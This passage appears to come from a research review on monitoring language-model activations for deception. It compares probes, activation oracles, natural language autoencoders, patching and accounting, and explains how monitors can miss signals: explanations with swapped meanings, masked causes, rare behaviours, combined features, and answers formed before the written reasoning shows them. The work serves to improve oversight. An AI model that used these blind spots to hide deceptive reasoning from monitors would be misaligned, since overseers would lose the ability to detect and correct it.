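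*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) raises a more basic objection to the autoencoders. Suppose the first copy swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" in its explanations, and the second copy swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstruction is just as good, but a reader gets the opposite message. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that an explanation means what it appears to mean. The paper also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an autoencoder off with implausible explanations. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal autoencoder, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

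Denamganaï then tested the published autoencoders for two open models. Another language model, the judge, had to pick the true account of a conversation from among similar false ones. Scores ran from 0% for an uninformed ranking to 100% for a perfect one. Given the autoencoders' explanations, the judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. Given the conversation itself, it scored 92 to 100%.

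Another test measured whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running each model again without the hint gave the correct label. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect from the activations. The explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers could recover little about its effect from them or from an Activation Oracle's answers. The probe was the simplest decoder, but it found what the most flexible ones missed because it was trained on labels for exactly this question.

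Better training has helped only a little so far. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed four parts of the training recipe and call the gains in capability marginal, with larger gains in ease of use. False positives are also a problem. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 40% of one decoder's descriptions of models whose secret word was not "book" mentioned "book" anyway. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that oracles were most accurate, and their confidence most informative, when the auditor could list the possible answers and have the oracle score each one. This works for a secret word on a known list, but it gives up much of the advantage of asking an open question.

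### Changing activations and watching the output

The later layers of a model already decode its activations, whatever their format. Activation patching uses this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". As a measure, take the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris", and say this is −4 in the first run and +4 in the second. A researcher runs the French prompt again but replaces the activation for "France" at layer 10 with the one for "Italy" from the other run. If the measure rises to +2, the copied activation has produced this share of the full shift:

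(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 75%

The model must use something in that activation to tell the countries apart, and the researcher did not have to guess how the activation represents them. The remaining 25% may have reached the later tokens before layer 10. To investigate the format, the researcher can copy only part of the activation, such as its component along one direction, and measure how much of the effect persists.

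Patching requires two inputs that differ in the fact of interest and little else, and an output that depends on that fact. This is easy to arrange when the fact concerns a country, but it is much harder to write two prompts that are identical except that the model intends to deceive in one of them.

The neutral flash in the memory experiments, by contrast, was the same on every trial and supplied no information about the memory. Its closest counterpart is a fixed request. Boppana and colleagues cut off a model's written reasoning at various points, added the same instruction to give the final answer immediately, and recorded the reply. On easier questions, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS often gave their eventual answer from the start, well before a text monitor could find it in the reasoning. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy started near chance and rose as the reasoning went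 on.

Critics of the flash experiments suggested that the flash only reduced noise. That objection doesn't apply here, since a researcher can restart a model from exactly the same state. But the request might make the model work out an answer that it didn't yet have. The attention probes help address this doubt because, on the easier questions, they could predict the answer early in the reasoning, using activations from before any request.

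Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined perturbation with plain-language explanations of activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest of the explanation to match. They then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. The line then ended in "mouse" or a word that rhymes with it about half the time. In another test, the prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. This is better evidence than the rhyme test that the model used the information described, because the edit didn't mention a particular answer.

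### Two blind spots of perturbation

The first way this search can miss information is through the choice of what to perturb. In the networks that Lampinen and colleagues describe, an easy feature accounted for far more of the variance than an equally important hard one. A researcher who perturbed only the directions with the most variance would confirm that the easy feature matters and never test the hard one. Patching every activation in turn avoids this problem, but with 40 layers and 1,000 tokens, it would take 40,000 runs for each pair of inputs. Even then, if a fact is spread over several activations, patching any one of them might have no effect.

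Second, one strong cause can mask another. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request from a child, where either the danger or the user's age alone would be enough to make it refuse.

| Change to the activations | Model's response |
|---|---|
| None | refuses |
| Replace "dangerous" with "harmless" | refuses |
| Replace "child" with "adult" | refuses |
| Replace both | answers |

A researcher who tried one change at a time would conclude that neither fact matters, although the refusal depends entirely on the two of them. If the researcher already knew about the danger but not the other fact, they could remove the danger first and then repeat the search. Otherwise they have to test combinations, and 1,000 candidate features make 499,500 pairs. The same problem arises when there is a second copy of the same fact.

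### Accounting for the model's behaviour

Researchers can also estimate how much information is missing from the features they already understand. They rebuild each activation using only those features, run the remaining layers on the rebuilt version, and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. For comparison, they repeat the test with an activation that carries no information about the text, such as the average over many texts.

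In an invented example, the normal model has an average penalty of 2.0 bits per token. It rises to 6.0 with the uninformative activation and to 2.4 with the rebuilt one. The known features then account for this share of the layer's contribution:

(6.0 − 2.4) / (6.0 − 2.0) = 90%

The other 10% depends on the remainder, the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Researchers have few ways to look for a signal without first naming it. One is to rank texts by how much deleting the remainder changes the model's output, then read the highest-ranked ones. If those texts have something in common, it can serve as a label for a new probe.

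The calculation should use behaviour, because variance can mislead badly. Deleting the hard feature from the networks above would remove about 5% of the variance but leave one of their two outputs no better than guessing. Natural language autoencoders recover 60 to 80% of the variance, but that figure doesn't measure how much behaviour their explanations leave out. A good total also doesn't mean the features are the right ones. Temporal Feature Analysis and ordinary autoencoders explained similar shares of the variance but divided the activations very differently.

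An average over ordinary text can also hide a rare behaviour. If deleting the remainder added 10 bits to the penalty on one token in 10,000, the average would rise by only 0.001 bits. Researchers should therefore repeat the calculation on the situations that worry them, as far as they can create them.

A monitor can miss information even when the remainder is zero. Suppose two known features each take the value +1 or −1, and the model behaves differently when they match. The rebuilt activation contains both features, so the model works normally and the remainder is zero. But if each monitor reads only one of the features, none of them will detect the match. Checking the remainder finds information outside the known features, but not information in how they combine.

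### Judging a candidate signal

Each of these methods may find a signal that seems to track deception. Neuroscientists have long had to decide when such a signal counts as a representation. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence under four headings. In their notation, r is the response, s is the feature of interest and n is any other feature.

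| Criterion | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How much of s can one infer from r? | I(s; r) / H(s) |
| Specificity | How much of the variation in r does s explain? | I(s; r) / H(r) |
| Invariance | For a given s, does r stay the same when n changes? | 1 − I(n; r given s) / H(r given s) |
| Functionality | Does the rest of the system use r as information about s? | Effect of changing r directly |

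The first three run from 0 to 1. In medical testing, sensitivity and specificity mean the true positive and true negative rates, but here they mean something different.

The example of the two signs shows how sensitivity and specificity can differ. If r is the pair of numbers and s is whether their signs match, r has four equally likely values and H(r) is 2 bits, while H(s) and I(s; r) are both 1 bit. Sensitivity is therefore 1, but specificity is ½ because half of the variation in the pair is unrelated to whether the signs match. Each number alone has a sensitivity of 0.

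Pohl and colleagues use apples to illustrate the need for invariance. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red and all the unripe ones are green, a neural response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Including ripe green apples helps to distinguish the two. Similarly, if every deceptive message in a data set is about money and every honest one is about something else, a signal for money will have a sensitivity of 1 to deception. Once the researcher adds honest messages about money and deceptive ones about other things, in equal numbers, that sensitivity drops to 0.

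A decoder gives a lower bound on sensitivity, since a better one might extract more. So a researcher can't conclude that r carries more about one feature than another just because a decoder does better on the first. The data may also be too scarce or unrepresentative to show what the decoder could do.

Testing functionality requires an experiment. The signal can correlate with behaviour because both depend on a third factor, so Pohl and colleagues give most weight to changing r directly while keeping the stimulus and the task the same. In a language model, this means patching the activations or adding a direction to them. A monitor may not need functionality, but it does need invariance, because a signal that tracks the topic will fail when the topic changes.

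### What each method needs beforehand

| Method | What someone must know or choose in advance | What can stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The property, labelled examples, the layer and how to combine tokens | Which direction carries the property |
| Quadratic or higher polynomial probe | The same, and the highest degree to try | Which numbers combine |
| Small neural network | The property, the layer, how to combine tokens and many labelled examples | The format within an activation |
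| Attention over tokens | The property, the layer and labels for whole texts | Which tokens carry the property |
| Activation Oracle | A question to ask and preferably a list of possible answers | The format, if the oracle has learned to read it |
| Natural language autoencoder | The layer and tokens to describe, and a way to check the claims | The property and its labels |
| Activation patching | Two inputs that differ in the fact, and an output that depends on it | The format |
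| Fixed request | A question whose answer would reveal the information | The format and the place |
| Accounting | A set of known features and a behaviour to measure | What the remainder contains |
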